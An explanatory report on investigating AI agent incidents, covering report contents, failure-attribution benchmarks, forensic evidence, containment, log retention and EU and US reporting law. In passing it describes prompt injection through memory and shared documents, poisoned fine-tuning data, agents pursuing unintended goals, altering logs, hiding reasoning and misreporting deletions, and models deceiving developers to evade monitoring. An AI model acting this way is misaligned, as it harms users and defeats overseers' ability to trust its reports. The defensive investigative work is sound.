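Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts from universities and industry on what a report about a compromised agent should contain. They describe the framework of Ezell and colleagues as one for non-security incidents, although EchoLeak, its main case study, is a security flaw. They propose several additions:

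- Memory. The report should include what the agent read from and wrote to its stored memory. An attacker can plant an instruction there that takes effect in a later session, when the user's request looks entirely innocent.
- Delegation. One agent may receive a task from another, which received it from a person. The report should trace this chain and give the identity and permissions behind each tool call.
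- Trust boundaries. Investigators need to know which users, tools and agents the system was set up to trust, because an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted source.
- Communication between agents. The report should include their messages, the planned arrangement of agents and the arrangement that actually operated. The fault may arise only from their interaction, as Leveson's method allows.
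- Autonomy. The independence that the design allowed may differ from what the agent exercised. If an agent wrote code that exposed private data and a person approved it, the inquiry has to cover the approval as well as the code.

These records would do little to explain a simple failure such as the laptop purchase, but they could be decisive when an attacker works through several agents over weeks. They would also be expensive to store and full of sensitive material. Pustozerova and colleagues do not settle which fields should be compulsory or how long before and after an incident logging should run. They also warn that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack that leaves no trace in it, and that a compromised agent might alter its own logs.

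### Who has to cooperate

The proposals depend on four assumptions: there is a known developer or deployer, it kept the logs, investigators can ask for them, and the developer or deployer can act on the findings. The first and last held in the EchoLeak case, because Microsoft had built Copilot and could change it for every customer.

The assumptions fail more easily when a private individual downloads an open-weight model and runs an agent at home. The model's developer may never receive a record of what the agent did. The activity log, if there is one, is on the individual's computer, and investigators may not know whose computer that is. If they find a flaw in the model, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded.

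Ezell and colleagues are open about many of the framework's weaknesses. They write that it "does not cover every possible cause of AI agent incidents", and their appendix lists 13 limitations in five groups:

- framework scope: "non-exhaustive coverage" and "emerging factors";
- theoretical foundation: "high-level cognitive errors" and "evolving understanding";
- institutional challenges: "absent reporting infrastructure", "expertise shortages" and "lack of accountability mechanisms";
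- privacy and legal constraints: "sensitive data restrictions", "unclear legal landscape" and "limited data access";
- operational constraints: "short data retention", "reconstruction difficulties" and "voluntary adoption".

Without regulation, "voluntary adoption" means the scheme relies on developers and deployers choosing to cooperate. The list does not include an agent whose deployer nobody can identify.

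### Can the framework handle an agent with the wrong goal?

AI Investigations, a website for practitioners, objects that the framework omits goal-directed cases, in which an incident resembles deliberate misconduct rather than malfunction, and does not cover how to compare rival hypotheses. The site's maintainer, who has a background in security and investigations, is identified only as "ESI", so readers have to judge the objection by its reasoning.

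The first part is overstated, because Ezell and colleagues' appendix lists feedback that rewards an undesirable substitute goal, such as winning human approval, and training that reinforces the wrong goal, such as seeking power as a means to other ends. It also lists "incorrect selection and/or prioritization of goals" as a decision-making error. One of their examples is an agent that tries to manipulate a user into buying a product instead of finding one that meets the user's needs.

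The framework has a place for different explanations of what an agent did but no procedure for choosing between them. Suppose a company tells an agent to leave an archive alone and the agent deletes it. The agent may have malfunctioned because the scaffolding dropped the instruction. An employee may have secretly told it to delete the archive. Or it may have been pursuing an unintended goal, such as freeing disk space by any means to finish its task.

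One standard way to compare two explanations is to ask how much more likely a piece of evidence would be under one than under the other:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | unintended goal) / P(evidence | malfunction).

Suppose the reasoning text mentions a lack of disk space. An agent that never received the instruction might write the same thing, so the ratio could be close to 1 and the evidence would barely change the odds. A log showing that the instruction reached the model is far more informative. If, for illustration, investigators would expect such a log in 95% of cases with an unintended goal but only 5% of cases in which the scaffolding dropped the instruction, it would multiply the odds in favor of an unintended goal by 19. The log would not help rule out a secret instruction, which investigators would have to look for elsewhere in the inputs.

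The appendix's categories can also be hard to separate. The same deletion could fit either "misinterpretation of user or developer intentions" or incorrect goal selection. The OECD's record of the PocketOS deletion has the same ambiguity.

An early draft procedure from AI Investigations recommends repeating the incident many times, reporting how often the behaviour recurs, and changing one condition at a time. In the archive case, an investigator could vary the available disk space. If the agent kept the archive when space was plentiful but deleted it whenever space ran short, that would support the unintended-goal explanation. The site acknowledges that investigators often cannot distinguish malfunction, misuse and misalignment (its term for an agent pursuing a goal its developers did not intend) from behaviour alone.

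### Finding the fault in a log

Investigators who have a log still have to find the point where things went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this automatically. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together on questions that require web searches, calculation or reading files. For each failure, the model being tested has to name the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive error.

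The definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. An action by agent *i* at step *t* is a decisive error if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that action corrected) = 0,

assuming that the later steps adjust to the correction. If several actions qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, and where necessary they visited the websites the agents had used. They spent about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per log. Each was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

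Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for naming the responsible agent, averaging 53.5% accuracy. Showing it the log one step at a time worked best for finding the decisive step, but accuracy averaged only 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the step 19.1% of the time in the short logs and 4.2% in the long ones. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

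The whole-log method did better on the long logs when Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, scoring 43.1%. A tool with that accuracy could suggest where a human investigator should start reading, but its suggestion would be wrong more than half the time.

Later work has improved on these results. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to map how each step depended on earlier ones, then estimate how far correcting a suspect step would repair the outcome. In one run, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete information at step 8, a coordinating agent passed it on at step 9, and an assistant invented an answer at step 12. The method selected step 12 because it estimated that correcting that step would help most. The estimate came from a simulation by a language model that had access to the right answer, not from rerunning the agents.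 Wang and colleagues warn that relying on such tools without human oversight could lead people to misjudge responsibility.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models by prompting them directly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the responsible agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was best at finding the decisive step in short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 was best in long ones. Judging by the percentages, the test sets had only about 63 short and 28 long logs, so one long log changes a score by more than three percentage points.

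Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open-weight models. For one model, Qwen 7B, a classifier found the decisive step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. They conclude that the activations contain information about failures that is missing from the models' answers. A classifier trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark may also have learned where such errors tend to occur, which would help less with an unfamiliar agent.

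The Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not the inputs it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full inputs, outputs, tool records and system designs. The paper's best method for reading logs found the decisive step in 30.3% of cases when it had all of this information, compared with about 17% when it had only the outputs. Rerunning the agents from a suspect step raised the 30.3% to 33.3%.

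| Test | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, average over short and long logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, short logs | Not reported | 53.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, long logs | Not reported | 24.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short logs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long logs | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
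| Chen and colleagues, full logs and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The rows show the best result in each test and are only roughly comparable, since the tests used different models, logs and information. The figures from Chen and colleagues are for a tool that has the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy on full logs fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. An investigator may also lack the correct answer when nobody has established what the agent should have done.

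The benchmarks also define the responsible step differently. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker that was supposed to catch the error and didn't. Both rules are reasonable, but in the Tempe crash the first would assign responsibility to the software for its early misclassification of the pedestrian, and the second to the safety driver, who was there to catch the software's mistakes.

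Experts disagree even when they work from the same instructions. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three specialists independently labelled every step of 289 logs. They differed on which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one specialist might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. When the researchers sampled several answers from each model, the explanations closely matched the experts' reasoning.

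A developer can use a set of plausible explanations to fix several weaknesses at once, but an investigator who has to decide whether the developer or the deployer made the error still needs grounds for choosing among them. These benchmarks also contain only failures at ordinary tasks, such as answering a question or repairing code. An agent that deletes an archive to free disk space may complete its task, so an investigator would have to define the failure before looking for the step that caused it.

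## What evidence can be collected, and what does it prove?

The benchmarks for finding an agent's decisive error all provide the log. In a real inquiry, investigators first have to obtain the log, and they may have to convince a court or regulator that nobody has altered it. AI forensics is the investigation of AI systems after an incident, using evidence that can withstand such a challenge. (Some writers use the same name for using AI in ordinary digital forensics, such as sorting the files on a seized laptop.) Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that what investigators can conclude depends mainly on which parts of the system they can access.

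### Three levels of access

Investigators with white-box access have the model's weights (its learned parameters), its training data and the records of how it was trained. Usually only the model's developer has this access. Grey-box access covers prompts, logs, tool calls, settings and the documents the system searches for answers, but not the model itself. A company that builds a service on someone else's model typically has grey-box access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common situation. With black-box access, investigators see only what went into the system, what came out and when.

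| Phase | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data, configuration and logs | Prompts, logs, tool calls, document store | Inputs, outputs and timing |
| Preservation | Signed copies of weights and datasets | Dated snapshots of logs, documents and settings | Transcripts and the reported model version |
| Analysis | Tracing behaviour to training data, comparing weights with a known good version | Matching up logs, reconstructing attacks, rerunning available components | Probing the system or studying an imitation of it |
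| Reporting | A causal account | A partial reconstruction with probabilities | A description of behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

Real cases are often messier. An investigator might have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt.

### One fraud, three investigations

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the three levels with an invented incident. A regulated financial advice firm runs an assistant, based on another company's model, that can search a document store and carry out transactions. Over several weeks the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the data used for fine-tuning (extra training for a particular job), corrupted a document in the store or injected a malicious prompt. The cause could also be a model update or weak checks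 on transactions.

The firm has grey-box access. It freezes the document store and exports its logs with timestamps and hashes (short codes that change if anyone alters the file). It finds that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give this finding medium confidence. The finding narrows the list of causes, but the firm can't examine the training, and the checks may still have been too weak to stop the transaction.

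The model's provider, which has white-box access, preserves the weights and fine-tuning data. It then uses training data attribution to estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour. This links the steering to poisoned examples, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun give that result high confidence. They also warn that these techniques are often approximate for large models and hard for others to reproduce, so the results are indicators rather than automatic proof. The provider is also investigating its own product, which makes it a weaker source.

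An outside regulator with black-box access starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator builds a surrogate, a model that imitates the original's responses, and uses it to show that the harmful behaviour is systematic. The regulator cannot tell whether the model or the inputs caused the behaviour, so it has low confidence in its conclusion about the cause.

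In its final report, the firm combines the results and grades each claim separately. It has high confidence that the fine-tuning data was poisoned, medium confidence in its account of how the problem passed through its own system, and low confidence in the externally observed behaviour because the model has since changed. That last grade seems too low for the saved conversations, which remain good evidence of what the assistant told clients, but it is fairer for the regulator's attempt to explain or repeat those conversations.

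The example shows how access limits an inquiry, but its confidence levels are assumptions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow across a set of real investigations. They advise investigators to also consider whether the model produced the harmful result while working normally, without any attack.

### What disappears first

Digital investigators traditionally collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for AI systems, from the most volatile evidence to the most stable:

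1. accelerator memory, which holds the model's intermediate calculations on the AI chip until another request overwrites them;
2. the context window, meaning all the text the model received for one response, including instructions and retrieved documents;
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit;
4. the memory of the computer running the agent's software;
5. logs of requests and responses;
6. the document store, which changes as people add and remove files;
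7. saved records of the agent's actions, and its stored memory;
8. the model's weights and checkpoints (versions saved during training);
9. the training data and the records of how the developer used it.

The first three usually survive only if someone set up recording before the incident. The last two can last for years, but they normally stay with the developer, so the people harmed often cannot get the evidence that would best explain what happened.

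The order is only a guide, because software settings can make one kind of record last much longer than another, as a study of the personal assistant OpenClaw shows.

### What an agent leaves on a computer

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and control through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed it on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions and copied the disk after each one. They compared consecutive copies to see which files each action had created, changed or deleted, and sorted the results into five classes.

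| Class | What it helps to establish | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the model interpreted a request | Reasoning text, changes of model |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and could do | Settings, persona files, account credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What information it had stored | Memory notes, profile of the user |
| Communication and input/output | Who contacted it and what they could see | Messages, attachments, channel settings |
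| Actions and effects | What it did | Tool calls and results, histories of scheduled tasks |

The richest source is the session transcript, which contains messages, reasoning text and every tool call with its result. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript instead of erasing it. OpenClaw also keeps separate runtime logs, but it deletes any that are more than 24 hours old when the logging component starts, so someone who restarts the agent to see if it still works may erase them. Those logs are worth saving because a tool call that appears in them but not in the transcript may mean that someone or something edited the transcript.

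Transcripts can also mislead investigators. OpenClaw's main agent can pass part of a job to a subagent, whose transcript labels the main agent's instruction as a "user" message. An investigator who didn't know this could blame a person for an instruction that came from the main agent. With some models, OpenClaw also hides reasoning text and tool calls from the user, so a step's presence in the transcript doesn't prove that the user knew about it.

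Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The last category matters because OpenClaw does not store the context window. Investigators have to approximate it from memory notes, settings and the transcript, all of which may have changed since the incident. If someone edited a memory file by hand, the transcript would not show the edit.

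Identical requests do not always leave identical traces either. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of periodic duties instead. They identify three sources of this nondeterminism:

- the model chooses its words and tools partly at random;
- OpenClaw assembles a slightly different context each time as files and memory change;
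- outside services return different responses at different times.

Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same between runs, while reasoning text, tool choices and the agent's own notes varied. An empty list of scheduled tasks therefore does not prove that the user never asked for a reminder.

Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and did not test how long the evidence lasts. They checked their five classes against published findings on ChatGPT's mobile app and AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents. All the findings fitted the classes. However, the AutoGen study had recovered no reasoning text or structured records of actions, so investigators can't assume that other agents keep transcripts as complete as OpenClaw's.

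### Stopping an agent without losing the evidence

In a conventional cyberattack, responders isolate the affected computer. If responders stop an AI agent by killing its process, they also destroy its context window and anything else it held only in memory. Letting the agent continue preserves that evidence but may allow more harm.

AI Investigations' *First Hours*, a draft guide that its maintainer says has not yet been tested in a real incident, recommends using the mildest measure that stops the harm. Responders should first revoke the agent's passwords and access tokens at the services it uses, so that it can keep running but can no longer act through those accounts. If that is not enough, they can disconnect it from the network, and then suspend the process, which freezes it with its memory intact. They should kill the process only if nothing else works. Protecting people from physical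 danger takes priority over following this order.

An agent may ignore a "stop" message typed into its chat window, so responders should not rely on one. They should also look for scheduled tasks, subagents and new accounts that could remain active after the main process has stopped.

### Can an agent explain its own actions?

An agent's explanation of its own action may be wrong. The explanation is usually fluent, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text and may have no accurate record of what caused the action. AI Investigations treats such statements as "artifacts, not testimony". In the Replit case, for example, a coding agent produced the false statement that nobody could restore a deleted database. Asking the agent too early also adds new material to the session that investigators are trying to preserve. The guide advises witnesses to write down their own recollections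 first, preferably before they read what the agent produced.

Reasoning text has the advantage that the model wrote it before acting, but companies such as Anthropic and Google often supply a summary and an encrypted version instead of the full text. OpenClaw can save only what it receives. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detailed and useful, but they also cite research showing that reasoning models frequently don't mention the cues that influenced their answers. Training can make this worse. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour instead.

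Investigators can use an agent's reasoning and its claims as leads, provided that they look for support in records the agent could not have written or changed. If the reasoning quotes a sentence that appears in only one email, that is strong evidence that the email reached the model, even if the stated reason for acting on it is wrong. Investigators can also easily check an agent's claim that a backup is missing.

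### How long do vendors keep the records?

When an agent uses a model over the internet, the model's vendor may keep a copy of each request, though perhaps not for long. This copy can be especially valuable because it normally includes the context window, which software such as OpenClaw does not save.

By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded. Anthropic's standard terms are similar, although its pages describe them differently. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that the company deletes inputs and outputs sent through its API, the interface that other software uses to call its models, within 30 days. Its more recent *API and data retention* says that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for a group of advanced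 models. An investigator should therefore expect these records to last no more than 30 days.

| Arrangement in late 2026 | Retention of prompts and responses | Important exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to protect against harm; some features keep data until the customer deletes it |
| OpenAI API, Zero Data Retention | None in abuse monitoring logs | Images that may show child sexual abuse; flagged content in some investigations of severe risks, after notice to the customer |
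| Anthropic API, default | 30 days at most | Up to two years for content flagged by safety systems |
| Anthropic API, Legacy zero data retention | None after the response | Legal requirements; up to two years for flagged content |
| Anthropic's Covered Models | 30 days | Longer for flagged content or legal requirements |

The Covered Models include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the 30-day rule, in force since 9 June 2026, applies even to customers who previously had zero retention, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic has since allowed eligible organisations to keep the safety data in their own storage. Where the records are kept also depends on who sells the service. If a customer uses one of these models through Amazon Bedrock, the retained data stays with Amazon.

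These rules serve mainly to detect misuse. A request that leads an agent to delete the wrong archive may look harmless to an automated filter, and then it would be kept no longer than usual. Outsiders may also learn of an incident too late. Companies in Manifold's review typically took more than two months to disclose an agent incident, and a 30-day log would normally be gone by then. AI Investigations recommends asking the vendor on the first day to preserve the records for a particular account and period. Someone who doesn't know which account ran the agent, or which vendor served it, cannot make such a specific request.

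### Reproducing an incident

The same input can produce different actions, so a single rerun of an incident provides little evidence about its cause. AI Investigations summarises this principle as "findings are rates, not facts".

Suppose a company's agent emails a customer list to a stranger, and investigators suspect that an instruction hidden in a shared document caused it. They rebuild the agent with the same settings, replace the email account with a harmless copy and run the task 40 times. The agent sends the list in six runs, or 15%. If 15% is the true rate, investigators who stopped after ten runs would have had about a one in five chance (0.85¹⁰) of never seeing the behaviour.

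Forty runs still give only a rough estimate. For an observed proportion p, n runs and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.15 and n = 40, it runs from about 7% to 29%.

The investigators then remove the suspect instruction, leave everything else unchanged and run the task another 40 times. The agent never sends the list. Fisher's exact test asks how surprising this split would be if the instruction made no difference. There are six harmful runs among 80, and the probability that all six would land in the first batch is C(40,6)/C(80,6), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Doubling this to include the opposite result gives

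2 × C(40,6)/C(80,6) ≈ 0.03.

The result is fairly good evidence that the instruction makes this agent more likely to leak the list. The evidence would be weaker if the investigators had tried 20 changes and reported only the one that worked, so they should repeat the comparison with fresh runs. They should also alternate between the two versions, in case the vendor changes the model partway through.

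The experiment does not prove that the instruction caused the original leak. The instruction was not sufficient, since the agent behaved properly in 34 of the 40 runs that included it. It may not have been necessary either, because zero leaks in the 40 runs without it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. If that rate were 5%, removing the instruction would still leave about a third as many leaks.

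The original run may also have differed from the reconstruction. The agent might have had another note in its memory, or an employee might have told it to send the list. To connect the experiment to the incident, investigators need evidence recorded at the time, such as a log showing that the document with the instruction was in the agent's context just before it sent the email. Combined with reruns showing that the instruction can have this effect, such a log is strong evidence that the instruction caused the agent to send the email, though it doesn't rule out another cause.

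All of this assumes that the investigators are testing the right model. Vendors can update or retire a model without telling its users, and the version name in an old log may not identify every relevant setting. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record of the model version, settings, documents and serving conditions that produced a particular behaviour. Without this record, a failed reproduction could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the vendor has changed the model.

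### What can an outsider responsibly conclude?

If the saved conversations are authentic, the regulator in the financial example can still report what the assistant recommended, to whom and how often. It can also test the current service or a surrogate to measure how often the behaviour appears, and report the result with an uncertainty interval and the test conditions. Finally, it can rule out explanations that contradict the record. For example, if the assistant was recommending the product before a model update, that update cannot have started the problem.

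The regulator should not report that poisoned training data caused the behaviour, or that the model it tested was the one clients used, unless the provider supplies evidence. A surrogate model that imitates the assistant's answers may produce them for different reasons, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun find that the field still lacks good ways to quantify that uncertainty. They advise black-box investigators to request the provider's records early and to state in the report what access they did not get.

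Uncertainty about the cause doesn't have to prevent action. If the assistant is still recommending a fraudulent product, the regulator has good reason to want it switched off, whether the fault lies in the training data, the document store or the prompt. The regulator needs to know the cause to decide who should pay and what has to change before the firm switches the assistant back on.

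## Who must report or investigate under the law?

The regulator in the financial example could ask for the provider's records, but the provider has to hand them over only if a law requires it. As of October 2026, the most developed AI incident laws are the EU's AI Act and a few American state laws. They apply mainly to companies that sell AI for sensitive uses or train the most powerful models. Reporting in this legal sense is narrower than telling someone about an event. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body.

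### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, grading students and running safety components of the electricity supply. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and AI that serves as a safety component in these products can also count as high-risk.

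The duty to report falls on the provider, which must notify the authority that supervises products in the country where a "serious incident" occurred. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole text, covers incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of four outcomes:

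- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss therefore does not meet the reporting threshold. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the threshold is also hard to apply consistently. For example, if a hiring system rejects older applicants more often, its provider has to decide whether this breaches EU discrimination law before it knows whether it must report it.

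According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, once the provider or deployer becomes aware of a serious incident, the provider has at most 15 days to report it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that affects people in several member states. Within these limits, the provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, suspecting a link is enough. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

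The provider is therefore the first to judge whether its own system caused the incident, usually before any outsider has seen the evidence. The deadline limits how long it can delay, but a provider that sincerely concludes its system played no part may never file a report for anyone to check.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must cooperate with the authorities and tell them before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, under Article 73, a provider that wants to retrain a hiring model to see whether its bias disappears must tell the authority first, but does not have to wait for permission. The article does not expressly require the provider to keep an unaltered copy of the old model, so a careful authority would ask for one.

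The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which under EU product safety law can include ordering a recall or withdrawal. It must tell the Commission about the incident whether or not it acts. The Act also gives these authorities access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and in some circumstances its source code. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep API records for only 30 days.

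Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems in use. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, for instance because the provider has not answered within 24 hours, the provider's obligations pass to the deployer, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the law firm Freshfields' commentary on the Commission's draft guidance. An employer whose software supplier has gone bankrupt could therefore have to investigate a hiring system without having seen its training data or design. It could reconstruct what happened to the applicants but would struggle to establish why the model ranked them as it did.

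Providers in some sectors have a narrower duty because they already report incidents under other rules. Providers of AI medical devices, for example, use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and report injuries under medical device law. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes the same division for other sectors with equivalent reporting rules. An investigator looking for all the incidents involving one system may have to consult several authorities.

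Since July 2026, some reports go to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the Office can request information, run evaluations, require remedies and impose fines. This arrangement puts the application and the model under one supervisor, but when one company builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the evidence can still be split between two companies and two supervisors.

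### When does Article 73 start to apply?

Sources disagree about when the duty to report incidents begins because the EU changed its timetable shortly before the main rules were due to start. When the Commission opened its consultation on incident reporting in September 2025, it expected the duty to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, then postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems.

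On a literal reading, the Omnibus did not postpone Article 73. The amended Article 113 keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 73 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states the general rule that provisions not already in force apply from 2 August unless the Omnibus delayed them.

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says incident reporting starts later, on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The structure of the Act supports these dates. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, are among the postponed parts. Until those rules apply, no provider has to report under Article 73.

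Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant part of Chapter III applies, unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply to these systems. A hiring system on sale in October 2026 would therefore fall outside Article 73 now, and could remain outside it after December 2027 if its design never changed significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

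On the most defensible reading, Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but creates no practical duty to report before 2 December 2027. A cautious provider could report earlier, and injuries caused by a product may already trigger duties under other laws.

The Commission's guidance also appears unfinished. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced only a draft, on 26 September. Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft on a page that already gives the new dates. Providers have some time to wait for a final version, but for now they lack settled answers to questions such as how indirect a causal link can be.

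### The most capable general-purpose models

A separate duty covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could harm people across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the provider to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission (2025) excludes this duty from its draft guidance on Article 73.

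This duty started earlier, on 2 August 2025, when the chapter on general-purpose models began to apply. Providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information from a provider and evaluate its model, and since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that don't must show that they comply in some other way. The Code sets these limits for an initial report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

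- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

Signatories update their report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. They submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it and keep the documentation for at least five years.

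The Code covers causes in more detail than Article 73 does. A report should set out the chain of events, the evidence that the model was involved and a root cause analysis. The analysis has to describe which outputs led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The report should also mention related patterns, such as near misses. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this information covers parts of both the system and the context.

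A model vendor can complete such an analysis only for the part of an incident it can see. Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's appointment records. The vendor may have the text that reached its model and the model's reply, unless it has already deleted them. It would not normally have the scaffolding's code, the permissions on the hospital's database or the conversation in which a manager asked for a cleanup. The five-year rule does not solve this, because it covers only documentation of incidents the company has already identified, not every log that might become relevant later.

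### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

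Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

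For this purpose, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through specified routes such as help with a biological weapon. The fourth kind of event is unusual because it can require a report before anyone is harmed. Reporting it also depends heavily on the developer's own monitoring, since outsiders would rarely see a model deceive the company that trained it.

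The report can be short, giving the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can submit reports too, but the Office of Emergency Services only has to review those from developers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 does not give the Office powers like the NTSB's to inspect the scene and subpoena witnesses, and it does not require the developer to publish a finding on the cause.

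New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, and it too focuses on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, but it allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Illinois also addresses incident duties in SB 315. None of these states has created an AI counterpart to the NTSB, though bills have proposed one.

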